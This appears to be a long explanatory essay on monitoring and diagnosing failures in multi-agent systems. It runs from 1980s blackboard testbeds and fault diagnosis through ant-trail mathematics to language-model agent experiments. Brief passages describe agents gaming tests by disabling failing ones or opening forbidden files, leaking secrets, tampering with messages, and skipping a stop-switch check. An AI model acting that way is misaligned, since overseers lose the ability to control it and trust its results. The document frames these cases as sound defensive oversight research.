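The testbed's trace listed, in order, when each module was activated and when it ran, along with the hypotheses and goals that resulted. A statistics program summarized each run for each node and for the whole network. A color display drew the nodes' current hypotheses on a map, where the user could compare them with the vehicles' real tracks. Experimenters could also attach their own measuring programs at fixed points, such as just before a module ran or when a message arrived.

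These records were much more useful because the experimenters knew the right answer. They had created the vehicles, so the testbed could calculate beforehand what a network with perfect knowledge would conclude at every level. It stored these conclusions in a hidden database, the consistency blackboard, and used them to mark the hypotheses in its output as correct or false. Lesser and Corkill also used the hidden answers to measure progress. Their measure rose as the network became more certain of correct hypotheses and fell as it became more certain of false ones. For example, if a node's belief in a nonexistent vehicle increased from 40 to 70 percent, the node's own records would show growing confidence, but the measure would fall. The testbed could also estimate how each message might affect the receiving node's solution, which helped to identify messages that distracted a node from better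 data.

The experimenters also used the hidden answers to adjust how accurate the modules were. After a module produced its candidate hypotheses, a second stage moved their ratings toward or away from the truth until the module had, on average, the accuracy the experimenters wanted. They could then test the same control strategy with strong and weak modules. Lesser and Corkill acknowledge that real modules have no access to the truth. They also note that the simulated errors were independent, whereas real modules that share a mistaken belief would tend to go wrong together. This second limitation matters for language-model agents because those running on the same model probably share many of its errors.

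The testbed took 15 to 20 person-years to build. Its larger simulations, with 10 to 20 nodes, needed three to five hours of processor time, so the first experiments mostly used four or five nodes. The experimenters could see everything only because one simulator contained all the nodes. In a real network, each node would have its own board, and collecting them in one place would require the heavy communication that the design was meant to avoid.

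### Noticing trouble without the right answer

A network that tracks real vehicles has no known correct answer to compare its results with. Eva Hudlická, who had worked on the testbed, and Lesser therefore designed a component to monitor the system's behavior and find the cause when something went wrong. Their 1984 paper, *Design of a Knowledge-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis System*, proposes two substitutes for a known answer.

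A diagnosis can draw on general knowledge of how a good tracker behaves. Over time, the tracker's confidence in its results should rise, and it should account for more of its data. The vehicles it reports should not exceed a certain speed or turn too sharply. If a rough survey shows that an area is full of signals, the node responsible for that area should not be idle.

The other substitute is internal consistency. Sensors overlap and a node can often reach the same result by several routes, so the results should agree. Predictions should come true. If one node sends messages about an area, the receiving node should be set to accept them.

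In a second paper, Hudlická and Lesser (1984), in *Meta-Level Control Through Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, give four criteria for detecting trouble:

- Many highly rated goals remain unachieved.
- The actions on the agenda have ratings that are too low, or the agenda is empty.
- Intermediate results have low credibility or contradict one another.
- Results arrive late, or none arrive for a problem that should have a solution.

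Checks like these need thresholds. In one example, a node tolerates rejecting up to half of another node's messages, and a higher rate starts a diagnosis. Designers also have to choose how closely to monitor. Checking low-level states catches a fault before it spreads, but it requires many more checks.

A node that grows steadily more confident in a false but consistent answer could pass all these tests. The testbed's progress measure would reveal the error, because it compares the node's beliefs with the truth.

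### A causal model of expected behavior

When the detection module finds a symptom, a diagnosis module looks for the cause. Hudlická and Lesser built a model of how the system should behave, and the module looks for the point where a run departed from it. A catalogue that matches each symptom with a fault would be the simplest method, but they argue that no catalogue could list every way a complex system can fail, and that combinations of faults would make it enormous. Using the model is slower than looking up a fault, since the module repeats its whole investigation even for a symptom that only ever has one cause. Ideally, they thought, a system would start with the model and gradually build up a catalogue from experience.

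The model is a graph of states connected by cause and effect. Its basic sequence has five states: a lower-level hypothesis appears, the system creates a goal to build on it, the system adds an action to the agenda, the action runs, and a higher-level hypothesis appears. When several earlier states can lead to a state, the graph connects them with a logical AND if all are required and an OR if any one is enough. Other links show whether increasing one quantity, such as a sensor's weight, raises or lowers another, such as a rating.

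The top layer of the graph shows only the main results, and lower layers fill in the events between them, so the module examines details only where something has gone wrong. Primitive states, such as the weight of a sensor, are at the bottom, and the module reports any that are wrong as faults.

Hudlická and Lesser describe four kinds of reasoning over this graph. Backward causal tracing starts from the symptom and works back to the last correct state. Comparative reasoning takes two similar objects, only one of which reached a desired state, and searches their histories for the difference that explains why. Unknown value derivation infers a missing value from the values around it. Inconsistency resolution compares two conflicting objects with a model of an ideal object to determine which is wrong.

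A third module, the strategy replanner, would then complete the loop of meta-level control by changing the settings that caused the trouble.

### A trusted sensor that had failed

In the main example of the second 1984 paper, a vehicle passes eight locations from left to right. Sensor A detects it at all eight. Sensor B covers only locations 5 to 8, where the system gives B's data more weight than A's because B is supposed to be more reliable, but B has broken down and is producing short bursts of noise.

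Suppose, with an invented formula and numbers, that a piece of data's rating is its signal strength multiplied by the sensor's weight. Where sensors A and B overlap, A's weight is 0.3 and B's is 0.9. A real signal of strength 80 from A gets a rating of 24, and noise of strength 70 from B gets 63.

The node builds a correct track through locations 1 to 4. To extend the track to location 5, the node would have to run an action based on data rated 24. Meanwhile, the agenda fills with actions based on noise rated 63, and these produce one short false track after another, so the true track doesn't grow even though the scheduler is working as designed.

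The detection module detects that the goal of extending the track has a high rating but has gone unsatisfied for a long time. The diagnosis module starts by tracing backward. It finds a track through locations 1 to 4 but none through locations 1 to 5, so something must have gone wrong between these two states. The next layer of the model shows that the action that would extend the track is on the agenda but has not run. The layer below that shows that it has not run because other actions on the agenda have higher ratings.

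A rating is low only in relation to others, so the module switches to comparative reasoning. It compares the neglected action with the one at the top of the agenda and traces both ratings back through the vehicle, group and signal levels to the sensors. There it finds that sensor A has a lower weight than sensor B. This is a primitive state, and the module reports it as the first fault.

A weak signal could also explain the low rating, so the module has to determine how strong the real signal was. The system has no direct record of this, and the module can't derive it from the two sensors because A detected a signal at location 5 and B detected none there, so no value fits both. The module then compares each sensor with an ideal one, whose readings should fit together. All of A's readings fit a single track, while B's never form a segment longer than two locations, so the module concludes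 that B is faulty.

The replanner's task would be to change the weights. If it raised A's to 0.9 and lowered B's to 0.1, the ratings in the invented example would become 72 and 7, and the action that extends the true track would rank above the noise.

In May 1984 the basic model was running, but comparative reasoning was unfinished and the replanner had not been built. In *Modeling and Diagnosing Problem-Solving System Behavior*, Hudlická and Lesser (1987) report a working diagnosis module that identified faults. They recommend comparative reasoning when there is no absolute standard of correct behavior, because the module can use objects in the system that did reach the desired state as its standard.

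The sensor example shows a risk in that approach, because the "successful" action at the top of the agenda was processing noise. The comparison was still useful because it led back to the sensors, where a separate test could decide between them. That test depended on the noise being incoherent. If B had produced a smooth track of a vehicle that wasn't there, its readings would have been as consistent with one another as A's, and the test could not have identified the faulty sensor.

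### Limits of the board and the model

Hudlická and Lesser's model does not describe the code inside the modules. They didn't need that much detail to find bad settings and broken hardware. But if a module's expertise was faulty, the diagnosis could at best trace a bad result to that module. The board shows which data triggered a module and what the module produced, but an observer has to guess the reasons.

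Diagnosis also depends on a correct model of what should have happened. In an example from Hudlická and Lesser's design paper, node 1 requests a vehicle track from node 2. Node 2 sends it, but node 1 is set to reject messages about that area, so its goal remains unsatisfied. The module traces the problem to this setting and reports a fault there. Hudlická and Lesser point out that the setting might have been right and the request wrong. The module's evidence shows only that the two conflict. To determine which is wrong, the module would need further information, such as which nodes can sense the area and whether the request was justified.

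### Language-model agents on an append-only board

About forty years later, researchers at the same university and in Tübingen returned to the blackboard to observe language-model agents. The boards in *Terrarium* are append-only, so they keep the history that an ordinary board loses when new messages overwrite old ones. The software also logs the messages for later analysis. A group can have several boards, and agents are assigned to them using a graph of which agents' decisions affect one another. This spares agents from reading irrelevant conversations, and the experimenters can still read everything.

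The researchers tried three scenarios. In one, ten agents schedule meetings to suit the attendees' preferences. In another, six agents choose outfits that should match some of the other agents' outfits in color and differ from the rest. In the third, eight agents decide when to run household appliances so that a group of homes draws less power from an unsustainable source. Each agent has private information, and a formula scores the group's combined decisions. The researchers searched for the best and worst possible scores and used them to put each result on a scale from 0 to 100. Like the testbed's hidden answers, this score is an objective standard, but it applies only to the final decisions, not to individual messages.

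With OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, an older and fairly small model, the undisturbed groups averaged 81.8 on meetings, 65.4 on appliances and 61.0 on outfits. The researchers then disrupted the meeting scenario in four ways.

| Disruption | Result |
|---|---|
| One agent asks another for private information that it should keep secret | The information obtained was 100 percent accurate |
| One agent works against the shared goal | Average score of 81.7 |
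| An outsider tampers with messages once, twice or three times | Average scores of 80.8, 80.6 and 79.1 |
| An attacker overloads the agents with text | The attack caused an error in all 30 runs |

The leak and the overload caused complete failures, while the other two disruptions had little effect. Scores within each condition varied by 5 to 10 points, so a drop of 0.1 or even 2.7 could easily be chance. *Terrarium* concludes that a single hostile agent is enough to misalign the whole system, but this result doesn't support that. It weakly suggests that more tampering does more harm.

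The leak is the most instructive result for an overseer. An agent can reveal a secret and still schedule its meetings perfectly, so an overseer could not detect the leak from the group's score. The researchers measured it by having a language model compare the information obtained with the real private data. They knew what the secret was and that someone would ask for it. An overseer reading the same log without this knowledge would have a much harder task.

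### Finding the step that went wrong

When a group of agents fails and nobody introduced the fault deliberately, someone has to find the cause in the record. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) calls this failure attribution, which means using the complete record of a run to identify the responsible agents and the critical steps. It is a modern counterpart of Hudlická and Lesser's diagnosis. Researchers disagree about what counts as the responsible step.

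*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats an error as decisive if correcting it would have rescued the run, and allows that several steps may qualify. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, look for the earliest error that played a decisive part in the failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the earliest step after which failure was inevitable:

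$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{every possible continuation after step } t \text{ fails}\}$$

Suppose one agent posts a false figure at step 5, and a checking agent approves it at step 7. Correcting either step would have saved the run, so both are decisive by the first definition. By Luo and colleagues' definition, the decisive step is step 5. Chen and colleagues would choose step 7, because the run could still have recovered until the checker approved the figure. The choice of definition affects which agent a developer tries to repair.

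Nobody can try every possible continuation, so Chen and colleagues had experts label 220 failed runs from three agent systems. The experts' independent labels agreed fairly well on the agent (0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and less well on the step (0.64). Chen and colleagues then varied how much information about each run they gave to a diagnosing program based on a language model.

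| Information given to the diagnosing program | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs and the right answer | 54% | 17% |
| Everything except the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Full record and the right answer | 66% | 30% |
| Full record, the right answer and the ability to rerun steps | 67% | 33% |
| Full record without the right answer | 59% | 26% |

The full record includes each agent's instructions and the messages and other information it could see when it acted. Without these inputs, an investigator can tell that one agent acted after another, but not whether the second had seen the first's work. Lacking the inputs hurt diagnosis more than not knowing the right answer did. A log of what agents post to a shared workspace is close to the outputs-only condition in the table, so an overseer who wants to diagnose failures should also record what each agent reads.

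Even with everything available, the program chose the wrong step two times out of three. The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. Early errors were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, where one agent directs several specialists. The program identified the faulty step in 8 percent of cases when that step came in the first third of the run and in 52 percent when it came in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early mistake, such as a bad division of the task, may not become visible until later work fails.

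A chronological log is hard to follow because it mixes the steps that led to a failure with much unrelated work. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) presents CHIEF, a system that rebuilds the log as a graph of causes and then tests which change would have prevented the failure. In one of the paper's examples, a directing agent notes the constraints on a search at step 14, and the agent that browses the web overlooks them at step 16. CHIEF resembles the 1984 method, but Hudlická and Lesser wrote their graph beforehand from knowledge of the system. CHIEF has to infer its graph from the failed run, so a mistaken link could make it identify the wrong agent as the cause.

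Luo and colleagues use simpler links. Their program starts from the final answer and keeps every step of the agent that produced it. It then works backward through handoffs between agents and recurring details, such as an unusual number or name. A language model reads the selected steps with an outline of the whole run and identifies the faulty step. They tested the program on two collections of failed runs, including LongRCA, whose 1,140 runs average 156 steps. In four comparisons, it found the exact step more often than ten earlier methods, including CHIEF. It beat the most accurate of them by only 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points, but used 66 to 90 percent fewer tokens than that method, which makes it more practical to examine large numbers of runs.

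The final search for the faulty step may not need a language model. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) uses one only to turn the log into a numerical sequence, which a small specialized model then searches. On Who&When, the older of Luo and colleagues' two collections, StepFinder was more accurate than the methods that had a language model read the log, and it took 79 percent less time than the fastest of them.

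These methods may work less well on agents that coordinate through a repository or a cache. Such agents might never explicitly hand work to one another, so recurring content would be the only link between their steps. A short directory name may be too common to match reliably. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes building traceability into text generation so that an investigator can recover each agent's contribution more directly. A simpler version for a shared workspace would attach the writer's identity to every entry and log every read.

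### What could replace the model of expected behavior

Hudlická and Lesser could describe in detail how a vehicle tracker ought to work. Nobody can do this for a group of agents told to improve a large program, since there are many acceptable ways to improve it. But an overseer can often state part of what should happen. Tests can check the result without specifying how the agents should reach it. A description of each agent's role also sets a standard. For example, an agent responsible for checking figures has failed if it approves a false one, whatever the best solution to the whole task would have been.

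Some of the general checks from 1984 need very little knowledge of the task. On a task board, an overseer could look for tasks that an agent claimed long ago and never finished, agents that are idle while suitable tasks are open, results that contradict each other, and unanswered requests. These symptoms don't identify the cause of a problem, and some will be false alarms because hard tasks also take a long time, but the overseer could use them to decide where to start reading.

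An overseer can test a suspected cause by correcting one step, rerunning part of the task, and observing whether it then succeeds. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, this improved accuracy only modestly and required a complete copy of the agents' environment. In a live repository, other agents will have changed the files by the time anyone investigates, so the overseer would need saved versions of the workspace as well as the log. Comparative reasoning takes less effort because the overseer can compare a failed piece of work with a similar one that passed its tests, but the successful agent may have had an easier task.

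Failure attribution also starts from a run that is known to have failed. If agents reach the right answer in a forbidden way, such as copying it from a file they were not allowed to open, the tests pass and there is no failure to investigate. Catching this requires expectations about which files and channels each agent may use, and a log that shows when an agent uses others.

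## How traces left in a shared medium coordinate agents

An ant colony has no equivalent of the scheduler that decides which module in a blackboard system acts next. Its workers still settle on one path to food, because each ant that uses a path leaves a trace that makes the next ant more likely to use it. Biologists measured this feedback on small bridges and described it with an equation, which also helps to show how someone who controls the medium can redirect a group without instructing any member.

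### The double-bridge experiments

Argentine ants deposit pheromone on the way to food and back, and they tend to follow the strongest trail. *Ant Algorithms for Discrete Optimization* (Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella, 1999) describes an experiment, published by Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues in 1990, in which a bridge with two branches of equal length connected a nest to a food source. At first the ants used both branches about equally, but after some fluctuation most of the traffic moved to one of them. Over repeated trials, each branch ended up with most of the traffic about half the time. A few more ants had happened to choose that branch early on, and their pheromone attracted others.

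Goss, Aron and colleagues (1989), in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, gave ants two branches to food, one shorter than the other, and most of the ants usually ended up on the shorter one. No ant had to compare the two. The ants that happened to take the short branch reached the food and started back first, so that branch soon had more pheromone, which attracted the ants that followed.

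An ant trail grows stronger as more ants use it, and the shorter path gets the stronger trail only because ants finish that trip sooner. If coding agents copy whichever solution appears in a repository first, the same feedback will favor the solution that was quickest to write, which may not be the best one.

The colony can also get stuck on the long branch. *Self-organization in Social Insects* (Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues, 1997) reports that when the short branch was added after the long one, the colony did not switch, because the ants had already marked the long branch too strongly. Another species, the black garden ant *Lasius niger*, avoids this problem. Halfway along the long branch, an ant often notices that it is heading almost at right angles to its goal, because it remembers the goal's direction, and turns back despite the trail.

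### The choice rule

Suppose that $A$ ants have already crossed one branch and $B$ ants the other. The probability that the next ant takes the first branch is

$$P(A) = \frac{(k+A)^n}{(k+A)^n + (k+B)^n}$$

The rule assumes that the pheromone on a branch is proportional to the number of ants that have used it. Ignoring evaporation in this way is reasonable for an experiment lasting about an hour. According to Dorigo and colleagues, simulations matched the behavior of real ants when $k$ was about 20 and $n$ about 2.

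With those values, if one path has had 10 crossings and the other 5, the next ant takes the busier path with probability $30^2/(30^2+25^2)$, or about 0.59, which is only a mild preference. At 100 crossings against 20, the probability is $120^2/(120^2+40^2)$, or 0.90. The ratio of crossings rose from 2 to 5, while the odds rose from about 1.4 to 9.

The constant $k$ determines how much traffic it takes before the trail noticeably affects the ants' choices. After a single crossing, the next ant takes the same branch with a probability of 0.52. If $k$ were 1, the probability would be 0.80, and the first ant's choice would practically determine the colony's. The exponent $n$ determines whether the colony settles on one branch. If $n$ were 1, the traffic would settle at a stable division, usually not far from half and half. When $n$ is greater than 1, a lead reinforces itself until nearly all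 the ants use the same branch.

The rule also explains why the late shortcut failed. If 500 ants have used the long branch before the short one opens, the next ant will take the short branch with a probability of $20^2/(520^2+20^2)$, or about 1 in 700. An ant that takes it leaves pheromone there, but hundreds of others will renew the old trail before another ant takes the short branch.

### Evaporation and lock-in

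Evaporation limits how long old traffic can influence new choices. If a trail loses a fraction $r$ of its strength at each step and receives new deposits $d_t$, its strength $s$ changes as follows:

$$s_{t+1} = (1-r)\,s_t + d_t$$

With steady deposits of $d$ per step, the strength levels off at $d/r$. Without deposits, it fades toward zero.

To see what this does to the colony's choice, suppose that ten ants cross the bridge at each step, each adds one unit of pheromone, and the ants apply the choice rule to the strength of the trails. (The traffic is invented, but $k$ and $n$ are still 20 and 2.) The total strength of the two trails then levels off at $10/r$. In the long run, the branches must receive pheromone in the same proportion as they already hold it, so

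$$\frac{A}{B} = \left(\frac{k+A}{k+B}\right)^2$$

In any solution, either the trails are equally strong or $A \times B = k^2 = 400$. If the total is 40 or less, only the equal solution is possible. Above 40, the equal split is unstable, and the colony drifts to one side.

| Loss per step $r$ | Time for an unused trail to lose half its strength | Long-run split between two equal branches |
|---|---|---|
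| 0 | Never | Closer and closer to 100:0 |
| 0.05 | 13.5 steps | 99:1 |
| 0.1 | 6.6 steps | 96:4 |
| 0.2 | 3.1 steps | 80:20 |
| 0.25 or more | 2.4 steps or less | 50:50 |

At a loss of 0.2, the colony has a clear preference, but a fifth of the ants still use the other branch and would reinforce it if it became better. At 0.05, almost no ants use the other branch. At 0.25 or above, the trail fades so fast that the colony never makes a collective choice.

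The threshold depends on traffic. With 20 ants per step it would be 0.5, so a decay rate that suits a busy group could prevent a quiet one from coordinating. Bonabeau and colleagues likewise point out that a more volatile pheromone needs more ants to maintain a stable trail. They describe the same effect in termites. If there are too few builders, the pheromone on a heap of soil disappears between one worker's trip and the next, and no pillar forms.

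Evaporation does not free a group from a bad path as long as its members keep renewing the trail. At $r = 0.1$, a newly opened branch would attract fewer than 3 percent of the ants, while the rest kept marking the old one. Designers of artificial ants, which are programs that search for short routes and good schedules, therefore combine evaporation with some randomness in each choice. Artificial ants also commonly wait until they have a complete solution before marking a trail, and the strength of the mark depends on the solution's quality. This partly corrects the tendency of trails to grow stronger through use alone.

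Many digital stores have no evaporation at all. *Axiomatic shared-medium coordination for stigmergic systems* represents decay as a separate operator $D$, which acts on the medium after each agent's update:

$$m_{t+1} = D(U(m_t, a_t))$$

In a typical digital store, $D$ changes nothing, so $r = 0$. An abandoned plan in a repository is as readable after a year as on the day an agent wrote it, so agents may keep building on it unless someone removes it or marks it as outdated.

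### Steering a group through its medium

White (2005) warns in *Expert Assessment of Stigmergy*, a survey for Canada's defence department, that questioning individual agents about their behavior may reveal little or nothing about what the swarm will do. An overseer can also work through the shared medium, because every agent that reads it responds to changes in it.

To compare the possible interventions on the bridge, suppose that $r$ is 0.1 and the colony has settled on the worse branch, so the trails have strengths of about 96 and 4. Raising $r$ to 0.25 would gradually return the traffic to an even split, but in a larger network it would also weaken every useful trail. Erasing the busy trail works at once, but the next ant would choose the better branch with a probability of only 0.59, so the colony might well return to its old path. Planting 100 units of pheromone on the better branch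 without erasing anything raises the probability of choosing it to just 0.53. Erasing the busy trail and planting 50 units on the better branch raises it to 0.93.

An overseer can also add noise. If one ant in ten chose at random, each branch would always receive at least 5 percent of the traffic, and the colony would keep gathering evidence about both. But some ants would keep taking the worse branch even after the colony had found the better one.

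Planted traces are most predictable when they do not depend on feedback. A queen of the termite *Macrotermes subhyalinus* gives off a pheromone that weakens with distance, and workers use its concentration to decide where to build the walls of her chamber. When experimenters placed a freshly killed queen in various positions, workers built walls at a roughly constant distance from her body, but a wax model had no effect. Bonabeau and colleagues call such a gradient a template. It does not require a critical number of workers or lead to several possible outcomes, as the double bridge does. A specification or directory layout that agents can read but not change could play a similar role in a repository.

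Inhibitory signals discourage an action directly, so agents don't have to wait for its trace to fade. When honeybees look for a new nest, scouts dance to advertise the sites they have found. Thomas Seeley and colleagues reported in 2012 that scouts from one site also give a stop signal to bees dancing for another. The scout butts the dancer with its head and buzzes briefly, which makes the dancer more likely to stop. This signal passes directly from one bee to another, so it is not stigmergy, but it helps break the deadlock when two sites are equally good.

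A shared workspace can hold lasting inhibitory traces, such as a mark on a file that agents should leave alone. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) presents a design in which coding agents coordinate through tasks and proposed changes on the code-hosting site GitHub, and check a stop switch before every write. An overseer can halt all the agents by changing this one switch, without knowing which agents are running. But if the agents do the checking, the switch does not stop an agent that skips the check unless the workspace also refuses the write.

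### Digital pheromones and puck-gathering robots

Parunak and colleagues adapted these ideas for unmanned vehicles. Their software divides a map into areas and stores numerical "pheromones" for each area, such as one for targets and another for threats. It adds up deposits from different sources, spreads them to neighboring areas so that vehicles can follow a gradient, and lets them evaporate. An operator can influence the vehicles' routes by adding or removing a deposit.

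For example, suppose a vehicle scores each area by subtracting its threat pheromone from its target pheromone. Area A has a target strength of 60 and a threat strength of 50, so it scores 10. Area B has 40 and 5, so it scores 35, and the vehicle goes there. Now suppose new sightings maintain the target strengths, but nobody confirms the threats, and their traces lose 20 percent per step. After four steps, A scores about 40 and B about 38, so the vehicle prefers A. This is useful if the threat has left, but the scores would be the same if a missile battery had only gone quiet. An overseer who relies on decay therefore has to choose a slower rate for warnings that would be dangerous to lose, or require a fresh observation before agents treat an area as safe.

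White noted in 2005 that many projects of this kind still existed only in simulation, and that engineers were reluctant to use stigmergic routing in networks partly because theoretical results were lacking.

Physical robots had by then shown that a group could coordinate without any pheromone, using the objects they moved as the trace. In 1994 Ralph Beckers, Owen Holland and Jean-Louis Deneubourg reported an experiment in which one to five robots gathered 81 scattered pucks into a single pile. Each robot drove about pushing pucks in front of it. When it was pushing three or more, a switch made it back away from them and turn in a random direction. A robot could carry off one or two loose pucks, but it left its load when it ran into a large cluster, so large clusters tended to grow at the expense of small ones.

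The average time to finish the task fell as the group grew from one robot to three, but rose with four and five. The larger groups spent more time avoiding collisions, and these encounters sometimes destroyed clusters. An overseer can therefore also influence the work by changing the number of agents, since adding agents to a shared workspace can slow the work even when every agent follows its rule correctly.

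### Language-model agents and a store that decays

Ants and puck-pushing robots respond to a trace in a few fixed ways, but a language model can interpret, summarize and rewrite it. Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, gave three agents a shared text store that decayed. The agents could also message one another and list the agents available for collaboration. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), by contrast, nobody told the agents that others existed.

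Each run lasted 100 cycles. At the start of each cycle, every agent received the cycle number and a short instruction to be curious and creative, to explore and to play. Agents had no memory of earlier cycles, and each could write or send up to 5,000 characters per cycle. As stored text aged, its letters and digits became more likely to be corrupted, and the store deleted each entry after about 16 cycles. Jones and Hauert made ten runs. Five used two copies of Moonshot's Kimi K2 and one of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the other five replaced one Kimi with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

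The agents preserved shared themes for much longer than 16 cycles by reading old text, summarizing it and writing it again, which reset its age. Some invented names lasted for almost the whole run. In all ten runs, the text also had more structured similarity across gaps of over 15 cycles than shuffled versions of it.

The groups dealt with decay in three ways. In four runs, the agents kept adding to a few large entries, and 38 to 52 percent of the stored text they read was corrupted. In another four, they wrote new entries each cycle and read them in the next, which kept corruption between 5 and 18 percent. In the remaining two runs, the agents created 824 and 1,690 distinct entry names, many of them long and descriptive, and often did not read the contents. The names did not become corrupted, but they disappeared when the store deleted their entries. Lists of names made up 36 and 43 percent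 of the text these agents read. So when an overseer makes only part of a medium decay, agents may come to rely on the part that stays intact.

Jones and Hauert acknowledge that their experiment does not isolate the effect of decay, because they did no runs without it. The agents were also instructed only to play creatively, and no outcome counted as a mistake. The runs therefore show that language-model agents can preserve information in a decaying store, but not that decay helps them abandon bad information.

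### Abandoning a wrong answer

*Waggle* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test by coordinating language-model agents. It trains a small model, Qwen3-4B, as a controller that every agent runs. An agent sees only its own evidence and the traces on its links to neighbors, so there is no single common store. Each trace concerns one claim and records how new it is, how much support and conflict there is, and how many steps remain before the trace expires. An agent that relays a trace cannot strengthen it, and the copy has at least one fewer step left. Agents can commit to a claim or post a "challenge", a trace that reports conflicting evidence and can lead others to reopen a commitment. A challenge serves much the same purpose as the bees' stop signal.

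In 40 test cases, the agents received evidence against a claim after they had committed to it. In the pursuit task, for example, the target suddenly moved. Zou and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time.

| Version | Cases in which the agents recovered |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 36 of 40 |
| Traces do not decay | 33 of 40 |
| No handling of conflicting evidence | 0 of 40 |
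| Agents cannot withdraw commitments | 0 of 40 |

The two zeros are less decisive than they look because they follow largely from the definition of recovery. To count as recovered, the agents had to reopen a commitment because of a conflict and then form a new one based on evidence, which is impossible if they cannot process conflicts or withdraw commitments. The result for decay is more informative. The difference of three cases could be chance, but the complete system recovered 3.89 rounds sooner and had 86 percent less outdated trace material than the version without decay. Decay seems to have cleared away old claims faster, while the challenges were the main reason the agents changed their commitments.

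Challenges can do harm if agents post them too freely. In ten smaller pursuit runs, the agents tried to post 170 challenges, and the software blocked 118 because no verified conflict supported them. Results also depended on how agents read the traces. With the same medium and decay rules, the untrained Qwen model recovered in 23 of 40 cases, while a fixed set of hand-written rules recovered in 14. An overseer who copies only Waggle's medium should therefore not expect the same results.

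### When the trace is a sentence

Ants and language-model agents can both renew the traces they follow, but an ant has to walk the path to do so. If the path is blocked or the food is gone, fewer ants complete the trip and the trail weakens. A language-model agent can repeat the sentence "the payment module is safe to change" without opening the module. In Jones and Hauert's store, text stayed mostly intact for about three cycles, so an agent that rewrote this sentence every three cycles could preserve it indefinitely, whether or not anyone had checked it. Decay then filters claims by how often agents repeat them rather than by whether they are still true.

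Waggle addresses this problem by making copies inherit a shrinking lifetime and requiring new traces to match an agent's own evidence. An ordinary workspace could do something similar by storing the date of the last check with each claim. A summary would inherit the oldest date among the claims it relies on, and only a new check, such as rerunning a test, could reset it. This is easy for structured entries like test results. It is harder in free text, where the software can mistake an old claim for a new one if an agent rewords it enough, and a quotation may lose the date and doubts that came with the original.

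Jones and Hauert's agents forgot everything between cycles, so a claim could survive only in the store or in their messages. An agent with a private memory file or a long working session, however, can write an expired claim back into the workspace days later. Erasing a trace therefore has a lasting effect only if the overseer also clears the agents' private copies or posts a correction that they will read before acting.

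The store can hide expired entries from the agents but keep them in an archive that only the overseer can read, so the history is still available for diagnosing problems.

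## How division of labor arises without assignment

Feedback makes the ants on the double bridge behave alike, but much other work needs group members to do different things. Division of labor is a stable pattern in which different agents do different tasks, and it has three possible sources. Designers can build roles in, as they did in blackboard systems, where each knowledge source had one kind of expertise. A person or program can assign roles to agents that could also do other work. The design in *Instant Software Factories*, for example, divides scheduled coding agents into eight roles, including finding problems, fixing them and reviewing the fixes. Roles can also emerge as the agents work. The source matters to an overseer because editing an instruction will usually change an assigned role but may not change an emergent one.

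### Response thresholds

One explanation of emergent roles in insects is that workers differ in how readily they respond to the same need. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg gave this idea a formula in 1996, and Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg (1998), in *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies*, extended it. Each task has a stimulus of strength $s$, such as the smell of neglected brood, which grows while too few workers attend to it. Each agent has a threshold $t$ for the task and takes it up with probability

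$$P = \frac{s^2}{s^2+t^2}$$

Suppose the stimulus is 5. An agent with a threshold of 1 takes up the task with probability $25/26$, or 0.96, and an agent with a threshold of 20 does so with probability $25/425$, or 0.06. The sensitive agent does nearly all the work, which keeps the stimulus low, so the other agent may look incapable of it. If someone removes the sensitive agent, the stimulus rises. The remaining agent acts half the time once the stimulus reaches 20, but it will probably start well before then. If the stimulus rises from 5 by 1 per step and the agent decides afresh each time, it has a 56 percent chance of taking up the task by the time the stimulus reaches 10.

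Removing an agent therefore may not remove its role. For example, a coding agent might deal with failing builds by disabling the tests that fail. If the overseer removes that agent, failing builds will pile up until another agent starts dealing with them, perhaps also by disabling tests. To end the role, the overseer has to reduce the stimulus by getting the builds repaired, or prevent agents from editing the tests.

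According to Theraulaz and colleagues, the 1996 model closely matched experimental results that the biologist Edward O. Wilson had published in 1984, and other researchers had found evidence of thresholds in ants and honeybees. In *A General Architecture for Robotic Swarms*, Brookshaw (2015) designed a general robot controller around the model's formula but concluded that the formula made little difference in the simple tasks used for testing.

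### How identical agents become specialists

Fixed thresholds explain how a group adjusts to changing needs, but not why its members differ. Theraulaz and colleagues therefore let each worker's threshold for a task fall while the worker did it and rise while the worker did not. In their main simulation, five workers could do either of two tasks, and each started with a threshold of 500 for both, on a scale from 1 to 1,000. Small random variations represented slight differences in the conditions each worker met. Three workers became specialists in task 1 and two in task 2.

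In this simulation, a worker's threshold for a task fell by 10 per unit of time spent on the task and rose by 1 per unit spent away from it. A worker therefore became more sensitive to a task if it spent more than one eleventh of its time doing that task. Suppose that, by luck, one worker spends 12 percent of its time on task 1 and another spends 6 percent. If those shares stayed the same for 1,000 units of time, the first worker's threshold would fall from 500 to 180 and the second's would rise from 500 to 840. At a stimulus of 100, the first worker would then take up the task with probability 0.24 and the second with probability 0.014, making the first about 17 times as likely to do so after spending only twice as much time on the task.

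Ant trails also turn small early differences into large ones, but they do so because one ant's action draws other ants to the same branch. Here, a worker that does a task becomes more likely to repeat it, while its work lowers the stimulus and so makes the others less likely to do the task. The total amount of work still follows demand. The simulation was set up so that each task required about a third of the workers' time on average. The three task 1 specialists spent about 55 percent of their time on task 1, and the two task 2 specialists spent about 80 percent of theirs on task 2. Each group also spent a few percent of its time on the other task, which brought the average for each task to 35 percent.

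Specialization also depended on how fast the workers forgot. In a version with 100 workers, every worker became a specialist when forgetting was slow, and none did when it was fast.

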